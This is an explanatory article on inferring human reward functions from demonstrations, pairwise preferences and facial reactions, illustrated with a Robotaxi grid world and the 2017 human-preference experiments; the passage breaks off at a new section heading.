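# Inferring what people want from their actions, their stated preferences and their facial reactions

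## Reward functions and three kinds of evidence about them

Reward inference is the problem of working out what a person wants from evidence they supply, and expressing it as numbers a machine can use. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the "agent") tries actions, receives a number after each one, and learns to maximize their total. The rule that assigns the numbers is the reward function. For chess, it can be as simple as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but nobody knows how to write one for most of what people would like a machine to do. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences, repeat a complaint from 2017 that reinforcement learning gives no guidance on the right reward function for a robot that should clean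 a table or scramble an egg.

Researchers try to infer a person's reward function from three kinds of evidence. Inverse reinforcement learning uses what the person does. Preference learning uses which of several alternatives the person says is better. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposes using the person's face and head movements while they watch an agent at work. The first two are large fields, and economists were estimating preferences from sequences of choices in the 1980s, before computer scientists had named the problem. EMPATHIC began as one small study, in which 17 people watched a simulated taxi.

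### The Robotaxi grid

Robotaxi is simple enough to illustrate all the definitions. A taxi drives around a map of 8 by 8 squares that starts with two passengers, two roadblocks and two parked cars. At each time step the taxi keeps its direction, turns left or turns right. At the edge of the map, the program forces it to turn towards the farther side. The reward is 6 for driving onto a passenger, -1 for hitting a roadblock, -5 for hitting a parked car and 0 for any other step. Whatever the taxi drives onto disappears, and two steps later another object of the same kind appears on a random free square. An episode lasts 200 steps.

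A *state* is a full description of the situation, which here means the taxi's square and heading and the locations of the objects. An *action* is one of the three moves. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. A *trajectory* is a recorded sequence of states and actions. Even this toy map has about 1.6 trillion possible states, counting only the taxi's position, its four possible headings and the locations of the six objects. Cui and colleagues judged the true state space too large to evaluate, so they had the taxi plan on a frozen copy of the map, where objects neither vanish nor reappear.

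The *reward* is the number for a single step. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first step and γ is the discount factor, which is 0.95 in Robotaxi. A passenger adds 6 to the return if the taxi reaches them on its first step, but only 3.8 if it reaches them on its tenth.

An action with a lower immediate reward can have a higher return. Suppose there is a roadblock directly in front of the taxi and a passenger just beyond it. Driving through the roadblock gives −1 and then 6 × 0.95, a return of 4.7 (ignoring anything that happens later). A detour that reaches the passenger on the fourth step is better, with a return of 5.1. But if other obstacles stretch the detour to six steps, its return falls to 4.6 and crashing is best. Somebody who sees only the crash could easily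 conclude that the driver likes hitting roadblocks.

The last definition is *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than what the policy would do on average in that state. If Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy, and V(s) is the expected return from following the policy from the start, the advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s). For example, suppose a passenger is straight ahead of a taxi, a roadblock is to its left, and the expected return after this step is the same either way. A taxi that goes each way half the time collects 2.5 on average from this step, so going straight has an advantage of 3.5 and turning left has an advantage of −3.5. For a taxi that always goes straight, the advantages are 0 and −7. The rewards are the same in both cases, but the advantages differ because each policy sets a different average for comparison.

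### Reasoning backwards through a person

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes its rewards. OpenAI's *Part 1* of an introductory course describes the reward as a signal that the agent perceives from its environment. In reward inference, the reward function belongs to a person, and the agent never observes it. The person wants certain things, sees what happens on the grid, and responds by steering, picking or frowning. The agent can observe these responses.

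Getting from the frown back to the want takes an assumption about how this person's wants turn into frowns. As Cui and colleagues point out, a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, and a learner that reads it the wrong way will learn something very different. The assumed or learned link from reward function to signal is the *human model*. Its place in the inference is easiest to see in Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence:

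P(reward function | signal) = P(signal | reward function) × P(reward function) / P(signal)

The left side is the probability of a candidate reward function given the signal, which is what the observer wants to know. The last factor in the numerator is the prior, the candidate's probability before the signal. The denominator is the same for every candidate and only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The signal affects the result only through the remaining factor, the probability that a person with this reward function would have given this signal. That factor is the human model. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the rule to turn prior knowledge and an expert's actions into a probability distribution over reward functions. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states explicitly that a researcher can use a different model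 of the expert, rational or irrational, and that each one just gives a different likelihood. Two observers with the same data and the same prior can therefore disagree about what somebody wants, without either making a calculation error, if they use different human models.

In Robotaxi, an observer who knows that the three kinds of object are worth 6, −1 and −5, but not which kind has which value, must consider six candidate reward functions. Cui and colleagues used these six and, in their main tests, gave each a prior probability of one in six.

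### The noisy-choice rule

The observer still needs a human model. The usual one treats the signal as a choice from a set of options, and assumes that people choose better options exponentially more often:

P(option) = exp(β × reward of the option) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

Researchers call this Boltzmann rationality, the softmax rule or the logit rule. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses it as a common form for many kinds of feedback. When the rationality parameter β (beta) is 0, the person chooses at random. As β grows without limit, the probability that the person takes the best option approaches 1.

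A human is now driving the taxi, with the passenger ahead and the roadblock on the left, and takes the passenger. The two options differ by 7, and with only two options the rule reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−7β)). This choice had a probability of 0.97 with β = 0.5 and 0.67 with β = 0.1. Applying Bayes' rule to these probabilities, and to the matching ones for the other five candidates, gives the following beliefs after this one choice. Each candidate started at 0.167, and the first row is the true reward function.

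| Passenger | Roadblock | Parked car | Belief if β = 0.5 | Belief if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −1 | −5 | 0.324 | 0.223 |
| 6 | −5 | −1 | 0.332 | 0.250 |
| −1 | −5 | 6 | 0.294 | 0.200 |
| −5 | −1 | 6 | 0.040 | 0.134 |
| −1 | 6 | −5 | 0.010 | 0.111 |
| −5 | 6 | −1 | 0.001 | 0.083 |

After watching the same driver do the same thing, an observer who assumes β = 0.5 is 95 per cent sure that the driver prefers passengers to roadblocks, while one who assumes β = 0.1 is 67 per cent sure. If choices are independent, the second observer needs five such choices to separate the true reward function from the one that swaps passenger and roadblock with the same odds that the first observer reaches after one.

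Neither observer ranks the true reward function first. The candidate in the second row penalizes roadblocks more than the true function does, which widens the gap between the two options and makes the driver's choice slightly more probable. Neither option involved a parked car, so the observer learns little about parked cars. The third row, under which the driver would most like to crash into one, therefore remains plausible.

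Doubling every reward and halving β leaves every probability the same, so "β = 0.5" describes a person only once the units of reward are fixed. The probabilities also depend on the set of options. If the driver could also have turned right into a parked car, then at β = 0.1 the probability of taking the passenger falls from 0.67 to 0.55. Jeon and colleagues warn that when the observer has to guess which options the person was choosing from, a wrong guess can make the inference worse.

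Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential rule for a person who settles for "good enough". They assume that the person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward, and otherwise assume as little as possible. A wider margin means a lower β. On this account, the driver who hits the roadblock one time in three is making mistakes.

Economists derive the same formula from a different assumption. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the decision maker makes no mistakes and always takes the option with the highest total value, but part of each option's value is hidden from the observer. If these hidden parts follow a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), the choices look random to the observer, with exactly the probabilities of the noisy-choice rule. The spread of the hidden values, which Rawat and Rust write as σ, corresponds to 1/β. A low β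 then means that the observer is missing a lot, and that the driver who hits the roadblock had a reason. Since both explanations give the same probabilities, watching more of these choices will not show which one is true. But they imply very different things about what the driver values. An assistant should correct the crashes if they are mistakes, but leave them alone if the driver had a reason for them.

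### Getting β wrong

Researchers often don't measure β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, observe that earlier work commonly left it out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixed one value for every kind of feedback. They tested how this affected learning in simulated grid worlds a little like Robotaxi, where the reward depended on the colours of the squares. The learner received five pieces of feedback and then planned with its best estimate of the reward function. They scored the plan by its regret, which is how much less return it earned than acting optimally would have. When the simulated person was very noisy, a learner that had first estimated β had much lower regret than one that assumed β = 1.

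Overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it. If the taxi driver slips and hits the roadblock, a learner who assumes β = 0.5 cuts the probability of the true reward function from 0.167 to 0.01, while one who assumes β = 0.1 cuts it only to 0.11 and can recover after a few more choices. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that after a mistaken choice, the likelihood of the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person never slips, the true reward function remains among the best-fitting candidates whatever β the learner assumes. They advise guessing low when a good estimate of β isn't available.

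To estimate β, researchers told seven people which reward function to pursue and observed how well they pursued it. The participants drove with deliberately slippery controls and compared pairs of trajectories on an easy display. Fitting β helped with the driving data but made no real difference to the comparisons, which people got nearly all right anyway. The sample is very small, but the result fits the common-sense idea that the same person can have a low β when driving and a high one when comparing trajectories.

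The rule is still the default. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls it the standard model of human decision-making, and proposes adjusting β for each answer according to how reliable that answer is likely to be. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the rule describes a failure to optimise and does not account for learning, so modelling a driver who is still finding out how the taxi handles requires a further assumption. Cui and colleagues had a similar concern, so they gave each of their original participants a practice drive to reduce the number of reactions from people still getting used to the task.

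### Acting, comparing, reacting

As that practice drive shows, one person can supply all three kinds of evidence about the same grid. When the person drives, they *act*, and the evidence is the route they take. When they watch recordings of two drives, they *compare* them and say which is better. When they watch the taxi drive itself, they *react*, perhaps by wincing at the parked car, and may not intend to teach it anything.

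Of the three signals, facial reactions fit least well into the field's usual methods. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, sorts learning from human feedback into demonstrations, goals and preferences, and facial reactions have no obvious place among them. They don't obviously fit the noisy-choice rule either. A comparison is a choice between two trajectories, and Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a choice among all the trajectories the person could have driven, but it is hard to say what a wincing person was choosing from. Cui and colleagues instead trained a neural network to link faces to rewards.

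Each signal reveals the reward only if certain things are true of the person. The driver must know the rules, see the roadblock and be able to steer round it. The person comparing two drives must judge them by what happened in them, and by the same standard each time. The watcher must be looking at the taxi, care how well it does and show that reaction on their face. If the model of the human gets such things wrong, which is called *misspecification*, more data may not help. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the human could infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

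## Learning from what people do: inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain a record of somebody's behaviour. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (Russell, 1998) posed the problem, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first methods for solving it.

Their case rests on the idea that a reward function describes a task better than the behaviour does. They argued that the field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *Learning from humans*, The Gradient's introduction for general readers, highlights this line. In Robotaxi, a program that copies a driver move by move needs a move for each of about 1.6 trillion states, but the reward function is three numbers. If somebody enlarges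 the map to 12 by 12 squares, the copied moves don't cover the new squares, but the three numbers still define a good drive.

Learning from behaviour also doesn't require asking anyone what they want, so it can be used to study animals as well as people. Ng and Russell wanted both to model how humans and animals learn and to build agents that behave well in a particular domain.

### Reward functions that fit

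Ng and Russell begin with an ideal case. The observer knows the map, the rules and the driver's whole policy, and the driver never makes a mistake. In every state, the driver's action must then have at least as high an expected return as any other action:

Q(s, driver's action) ≥ Q(s, a), for every state s and every action a

When the map and the policy are known, each Q is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so each comparison between Qs is a linear inequality. A computer can solve large numbers of these inequalities together.

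One such inequality comes from the earlier example of a driver who takes a four-step detour around a roadblock to reach a passenger just beyond it. To keep the sums short, we assume the game ends when the taxi reaches its first passenger. The rewards of a passenger, a roadblock and a parked car are p, r and c. The detour returns 0.95³p, or 0.857p, while driving through the roadblock would have returned r + 0.95p. If the driver chose correctly, r is at most −0.093p. With p set at 6, r is at most −0.56.

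Many reward functions pass this test. A reward of zero for everything always passes, because a driver who doesn't care what happens behaves optimally whatever they do.

Ng and Russell use a margin criterion to choose among the reward functions that fit. They pick the one that puts the driver's action as far ahead of the next best action as possible, added up over the states. They cap the size of the rewards, because otherwise doubling every reward would double the margin, and they add a penalty for large rewards to favour simpler reward functions. The criterion rules out the all-zero answer, whose margin is zero. But the driver's behaviour gives no reason to think the answer it picks is the right one. In the detour example, a harsher roadblock always makes the detour look better, so with a light penalty on large rewards the criterion pushes r down to the lowest value the cap allows, even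 though the true value is −1.

### What a careful driver never shows

The driver's whole policy specifies what the driver would do in every layout, including ones that never come up. In practice the observer sees only a handful of drives, and a good driver's drives leave out something important.

If a parked car replaces the roadblock in the detour example, the driver goes round that too, so c is also at most −0.56. Suppose the driver then completes a thousand drives on maps where a four-step detour is always available, and never hits anything. Penalties of −1 for a roadblock and −5 for a parked car fit all thousand drives, and so do −5 and −1, or −100 and −2. Only two of the six candidate reward functions from the previous section fit these drives, and they differ only in which hazard is worse. Another thousand drives of the same kind will fit both equally well.

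The observer needs a layout in which the driver has to hit something, such as this one:

| Taxi's column | Next column |
|---|---|
| Roadblock | Passenger |
| Taxi, facing right | Parked car |
| Parked car | Empty |

The taxi can go straight, turn left or turn right, and each move hits a hazard. Two routes reach the passenger on the second step. Turning left through the roadblock returns r + 5.7, and going straight through the parked car returns c + 5.7. A driver who goes through the roadblock shows that r is at least as high as c, which rules out every candidate except the true one.

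That settles the order of the hazards but not their size. For the size, the observer needs the driver to trade a hazard against time. If the shortest way round a roadblock takes six steps, the driver crashes, as the previous section worked out. Together with the four-step case, this puts r between −1.06 and −0.56. The same trick doesn't work for parked cars. Driving through one to reach a passenger returns 0.7, and the detour would have to be 43 steps long before that was worth doing. Two roadblocks and two parked cars can't force anything like that on an 8 by 8 map, so in this shortened game −5 and −50 look the same. (In the full game a detour also delays every later passenger, which makes crashing worthwhile sooner.)

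A related problem arises when features of the world tend to occur together. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) simulated people who weighed several values differently when choosing routes on a road network modelled on Shanghai's. Correlations among the values made the individual weights harder to learn. If every roadblock in Robotaxi had a parked car behind it, the observer could never tell from the driving which of the two the driver was avoiding.

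### Matching what the driver collects

The ambiguity is harmless for some purposes. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wanted a machine to perform as well as an expert at tasks such as driving, where the trade-offs are hard to specify. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In Robotaxi, the features are hitting a passenger, a roadblock or a parked car, and the weights are p, r and c.

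The return of a route is then the sum of its discounted feature counts, each multiplied by its weight. The four-step detour has counts of 0.857 passengers, 0 roadblocks and 0 parked cars, while the route through the roadblock has 0.95 passengers, 1 roadblock and 0 parked cars. If a taxi's average counts equal the driver's, its average return does too, whatever the weights are. The taxi can get a return of 5.14 on the detour even if nobody knows which hazard is worse.

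The method works in a loop:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature counts.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin.
3. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and add it to the collection.
4. Stop when no weights give the expert more than a small lead. Some mixture of the collected policies now matches the expert's counts closely.

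The final weights are a by-product. Rawat and Rust note in their August 2026 review that matching the counts is enough to imitate the expert but does not identify the weights. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a wrong reward function is acceptable if it helps with imitation, but not if the goal is to learn the person's real preferences. In the forced-choice layout, the imitating taxi would have no information to guide its choice.

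### A probability for every route

Real drivers are also inconsistent. They detour on Monday and crash on Tuesday, and a margin method has to treat the record as the clear winner under a single reward function. Ziebart and colleagues (2008) replaced the winner with a probability distribution. Many distributions over routes have the same feature counts as the driver, and they choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is as spread out as the counts allow and so assumes nothing further about the driver. On a map without chance events, this gives the noisy-choice rule applied to whole routes, with β = 1:

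P(route) = exp(return of the route) / sum of exp(return) over all routes

To fit the weights, the program looks for the values that make the recorded routes most probable. In each round, it calculates how many roadblocks a driver with the current weights would hit on average and compares this with how many the real driver hit. If the real driver hit fewer, it lowers r, the weight on roadblocks.

Suppose the roadblock and the four-step detour from earlier are the only two routes. At the true rewards, the formula gives the detour a probability of 0.61. With p held at 6, if a driver takes the detour six times out of ten, the estimate for r is −0.96, which is close to the truth. If the driver takes it nine times out of ten, the estimate is −2.75. If the driver takes it every time, there is no best estimate, because a harsher penalty always makes the record a little more probable. So perfect driving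 is again the least informative kind. With β = 1, and everything else about two moves being equal, the rule implies about 55 collisions with roadblocks for each collision with a parked car, so a clumsy driver's record would soon show which hazard is worse. That inference depends on the assumption that people slip in the way the rule describes.

The 2008 formula needs correcting when outcomes depend partly on chance, as they do in Robotaxi, where objects reappear on random squares. A route can have a high return because a passenger happened to appear in front of the taxi. The formula treats this luck as if the driver could choose it, so it is biased towards gambles. Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 with *maximum causal entropy*, which counts only the randomness in the driver's own choices.

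Bayesian IRL, Ramachandran and Amir's method from the previous section, assigns a probability to every candidate reward function. It applies the noisy-choice rule to each recorded move, using the expected returns of the available actions. Since there are usually too many candidates to list, a sampling program draws reward functions in proportion to their probability. After a thousand clean drives, the two surviving Robotaxi candidates each have a probability of roughly 50 per cent, which shows that the question is still open. A taxi that must act can plan with the average of the two, which penalizes both hazards at −3. If the observer already knows that people dislike damaging cars, the prior can favor one of them.

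Other methods also rely on a prior, though less visibly. Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's margin method is equivalent to picking the most probable reward function given a prior under which most rewards are likely to be zero.

Applying the rule move by move also has a side effect known as label bias. Suppose three routes are equally good, but the first splits off at one junction and the other two separate only at the next. A driver choosing evenly at each junction takes the first route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Ziebart's formula, which applies the rule to whole routes, gives each a probability of one third. An observer who sees the driver take the first route half the time would therefore conclude under Ziebart's formula that the driver prefers it, but would infer no preference under the move-by-move rule.

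### Economists had the same formula

Economists call their version of the problem dynamic discrete choice. A person makes a series of choices, each affecting later options, and the economist estimates the preferences behind those choices. Rawat and Rust show that maximum causal entropy IRL and the standard economic model are nearly identical mathematically.

The economists usually want to predict what people would do if conditions changed, for instance if Denmark cut its tax on new cars. Such predictions apply Ng and Russell's claim about transfer, and they also show where that claim is weakest.

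A count of the unknowns explains why. In any state the taxi has three moves. Their probabilities must add up to 1, so the driver's behaviour contains two free numbers per state, while a reward for each move is three numbers. Unlimited data on the driver therefore leaves one number per state undetermined. Given any function h that assigns a number to each state, the observer can replace the true reward r(s, a) with

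r(s, a) + γ × (expected h of the next state) − h(s)

and the driver's behaviour stays exactly the same.

For example, let h be 10 whenever the taxi is in the right half of the map and 0 otherwise. The new reward function adds 9.5 for crossing from left to right, subtracts 10 for crossing back, and subtracts 0.5 for each step inside the right half. On a long drive these extras cancel whatever the route, even though the function looks like that of someone who loves entering the right half and hates leaving it. Crossing over and coming straight back, for instance, adds 9.5 − 0.95 × 10, which is zero.

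Now the city puts up a barrier on the line between the halves, and a taxi that drives at it stays where it is. The learned reward for that move is still 9.5, because the move crossed the line on the old map. A taxi planning with this table will drive at the barrier indefinitely, so the reward function is useless on the new map even though it fitted the old one perfectly.

Robotaxi does not have this problem because its reward function has only three numbers, one per type of object, and none of them can represent a bonus for crossing a line. Restricting the reward function in this way is the usual remedy. Another is to fix the reward of one action in each state. In Rawat and Rust's 2026 model of people reading serialized fiction, for example, the reader can always stop, and stopping is assumed to be worth zero. If the fixed value is wrong, the model can still fit the behaviour perfectly while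 its predictions about new conditions fail. Where possible, it is better to observe the same person in a second environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that two environments with sufficiently different rules of movement determine the rewards up to a constant. For a taxi driver, those might be dry roads and icy ones.

There is some evidence that rewards can transfer. Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) trained simulated four-legged "ants" to walk by two methods and then disabled two of the legs. One method trained a policy to be indistinguishable from the expert's, and that policy failed completely. With the reward function learned by their own method, which has a separate term to absorb the h part, the ant learned a new way to crawl. Their guarantee covers only environments without chance events and rewards that depend on the state alone. In economics, Todd and Wolpin (2006) estimated preferences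 from the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treated group would change its behaviour.

The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is Google Maps. Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, to capture how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The fitted function improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent worldwide. This is impressive evidence that IRL scales, but weaker evidence about what travellers want, since many reward functions could recommend the same improved routes.

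### When the person knows the agent is learning

So far, the driver has simply done the job while somebody watches. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that this is the wrong set-up for a machine that is supposed to help. In its example, a robot that watches a person in the morning can learn that they want coffee, but it should not start wanting coffee for itself. A person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is also a poor teacher, because they never show the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot is left on the hotplate.

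In cooperative IRL, a person and a robot play a game in which only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a prior over possible reward functions. At each step, both act, each sees what the other did, and both receive the person's reward. The robot therefore gains by learning what the person wants, and the person gains by teaching the robot.

A small example can be solved by hand. A person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches. Then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, a very slight preference for paperclips. A person who maximizes the value of their own two items makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot concludes only that θ is above 0.5, guesses 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of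 each instead, their items are worth 1.00, but the robot concludes that they value the two equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.04 on their own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. They do better to make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554.

Even though the robot here runs ordinary IRL, which assumes an efficient expert, the person does better by not behaving like one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that efficient demonstration is not always the best policy and conclude that designers should expect people to depart from it.

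In Robotaxi, a driver with a clear road ahead, a roadblock on one side and a parked car on the other could hit the roadblock on purpose to teach the taxi, taking a penalty of 1 that the careful driver would avoid. A taxi that treated this as a lesson would learn which hazard is worse, but one running ordinary IRL would learn that the driver likes roadblocks. Teaching by demonstration works only if the learner is roughly right about how the person teaches, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their best solutions assume the person and the learner have coordinated perfectly in advance.

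Cooperative IRL games also take a lot of computation to solve. Such a game reduces to a planning problem for a single agent with one hidden fact, the reward function, so the robot needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about that fact. The number of options in the planning problem still grows exponentially with the number of possible reward functions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed that exponential factor by using the fact that the person already knows everything relevant. Its method also drops the requirement that the person be perfectly rational. In the larger games this made solvable, the simulated person taught the robot through its actions, and the robot interpreted those actions as teaching and earned more reward for the person.

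### What the observer has to assume

All of these methods infer what people want from their actions, so they assume that people act close to optimally for their own reward function. They also assume that any mistakes follow a pattern the observer has modeled correctly. Rawat and Rust point out that the success of reinforcement learning undermines the first assumption, because if a program can beat every human at chess, humans are evidently not perfect optimizers. They also find relatively little work on inferring rewards from people who fall short of optimal. Cooperative IRL loosens the assumption of optimality for someone who is teaching, but it needs a model of how they teach instead.

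The observer must also know what the person could have done. If a driver hits the roadblock because the steering has jammed, the collision is not evidence of what the driver wants, and an observer who thinks the driver could have turned will infer a false preference.

Beliefs are harder to infer because nobody can see them. A traveller may take a slow road because it is pretty or because they have never heard of the fast one. In general, an observer cannot work out both wants and beliefs from behaviour alone, so most methods assume that people have correct beliefs about how the world responds to their actions. Rawat and Rust stress that this assumption is implicit even in newer methods that learn directly from recorded moves without modelling the environment.

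Anderson and colleagues (2025) studied where professional tennis players aim their serves. Because a server almost certainly wants to win the game, they could treat the reward as known and infer the players' beliefs instead. They found that the professionals served suboptimally, and attributed this to distorted beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects the chance of winning. An observer who assumed accurate beliefs and inferred the reward would have had to conclude that the players wanted something other than to win.

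Finally, the person has to be able to do the task. Most people can drive a taxi round an 8 by 8 grid, but far fewer can fly a helicopter or control a robot arm with a dozen joints. A beginner who keeps clipping parked cars may know that they are worse to hit than roadblocks, and would say so if asked.

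## Learning from what people say they prefer

In preference learning, people judge behaviour instead of producing it, so the method helps most with tasks that nobody can demonstrate. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, a 2021 survey, gives the example of simulated robots whose bodies are nothing like a human's. Few people could control a one-legged robot's joints well enough to make it do a backflip, but almost anyone can tell whether it did a backflip or fell.

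The learner can also choose what to ask. A program with a simulator can generate one clip of the taxi hitting a roadblock and another of it hitting a parked car, then ask which crash was worse. The clips don't have to show good driving, or anything a person has ever done. Someone learning only by watching a careful driver would have to wait for a layout in which the driver must hit something.

Each answer, however, gives little information. Jeon and colleagues treat the possible reward functions as points in a space. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and the person makes no mistakes, one comparison divides that space in two and rules out one side. In their example, a demonstration rules out more reward functions because the person rejected every other route at once.

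### From an answer to a number

The usual human model here is the noisy-choice rule with exactly two options. Statisticians call it the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Chess ratings rest on the same idea: the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the model to short video clips and scored each clip by the sum of the rewards in it:

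P(person picks A) = exp(β × sum of rewards in A) / (exp(β × sum of rewards in A) + exp(β × sum of rewards in B))

Suppose the taxi picks up a passenger and hits a roadblock in clip A, and drives down an empty street in clip B. The rewards sum to 5 in clip A and 0 in clip B. With β = 0.5, the probability that the person picks A is 1 / (1 + exp(−2.5)), or 0.92. There is no discount factor, so the probability is the same whether the taxi picks up the passenger early or late in the clip. It is an assumption that people judge a clip by its summed reward, and a rival account holds that they judge it by its regret.

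The program isn't given the rewards, so it starts with a guess, usually a neural network that outputs a number for each step. It then adjusts the network to make the recorded answers more probable. The *cross-entropy loss* measures how badly the guess fits. For each answer, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the guess assigned to that answer. A network that outputs zero for every step gives both clips a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 per answer. The true rewards give a loss of 0.08 when the person picks A and 2.58 when they pick B. For a person who follows the rule with β = 0.5, the average loss is 0.27, and no other gap between the two sums gives a lower average. Doubling the gap to 10 raises the average to 0.39, because the loss is then much larger each time the person picks B.

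One pair of clips can't show which event earned the points. If the person picks A, the true reward function fits that choice no better than one that gives −1 for a passenger and 6 for a roadblock, because both give A a total of 5. The program needs other clips in which the passenger and the roadblock appear separately.

### Asking about the crash that never happened

After a thousand careful drives, the observer in the previous section still gave two candidate reward functions a probability of roughly 50 per cent each. They differed only in which hazard was worse. The program then asks the person which of two clips they prefer, one of the taxi hitting a roadblock and one of it hitting a parked car. With β = 0.5, a person with the true reward function picks the roadblock clip with a probability of 0.88. If they do, the true candidate's probability rises to 88 per cent, and a second identical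 answer raises it to 98 per cent.

Questions can also reveal how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, warns that a single pairwise answer may hide this, but several answers together can reveal it. Someone who would rather see four roadblocks hit than one parked car, and one parked car than six roadblocks, puts the penalty for a parked car at between four and six times that for a roadblock. In the shortened driving game, watching the person drive could not distinguish a penalty of −5 from one of −50, however long they drove.

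To choose useful questions, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward networks on different random samples of the answers and picked the pairs of clips on which the networks' predictions differed most. In Robotaxi, all three networks would soon predict that people prefer passengers to roadblocks, so the program would stop showing pairs that test this and show pairs involving the hazards instead. The method is crude, and on some of their tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) addresses the same problem for language models.

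With enough comparisons, an agent can in principle learn all it needs to find the best policy. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a 2023 result by Skalse and colleagues. If the person sees everything and follows the noisy-choice rule with a known β, their choice probabilities for all pairs of trajectories determine the return of every trajectory, up to a constant added to all of them. Different reward functions can still produce those returns, but they all lead to the same best policy.

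### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at once. In the first, an agent acted and learned, through ordinary reinforcement learning, to maximize the reward that the networks predicted. The second cut clips of one or two seconds from the agent's behaviour and sent pairs of them to a person, who could pick one, call them equal or say "can't tell". The third refitted the networks to these answers, which changed the reward the agent was trained to maximize.

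They also changed the model of the human. Under the plain rule, the chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero as the difference in reward between the clips grows, but people press the wrong key even on easy questions. So they assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random. Suppose someone mistakenly chooses a clip of a crash into a parked car over one of picking up a passenger. With β = 0.5, the plain rule gives that answer a probability of 0.004 under the true rewards, and the altered rule gives it 0.054. A single mistake is therefore much weaker evidence against the true reward function under the altered rule.

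The main tests used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each already had a reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to evaluate the results. They also blacked out the score on the Atari screen. Contractors typically took three to five seconds to answer and spent between half an hour and five hours on each task. They judged less than 1 per cent of what the agent did.

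On the robot tasks, an agent trained on 700 answers nearly matched one trained on the true reward. Contractors' answers ranged from half as useful as answers computed from the true reward to equally useful, depending on the task. On a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, the contractors' answers worked better than the computed ones, apparently because the researchers had told the contractors to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

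The Atari results, with 5,500 human answers per game, were less consistent. The agent learned a good deal on most games but often scored lower than one trained on the real score. It never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a driving game, the agent beat one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the real score, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. Each result with human answers comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

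The more striking results came from tasks that had no reward function at all. The researchers used 900 answers, given in under an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, without anyone demonstrating a backflip or writing a formula for one.

The learner also has to keep asking questions during training, because its behaviour changes. When the researchers collected all the answers at the start, the reward networks were trained only on clips of early, clumsy play. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to very long rallies.

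These experiments are good evidence that people can teach a machine a goal by answering questions about clips. They are weaker evidence about the contractors' own preferences, because the contractors were judging how well each clip met somebody else's standard. For the one-legged robot, for instance, the instructions were to judge clips first by movement to the right and to use height as a tiebreaker.

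### From video clips to written answers

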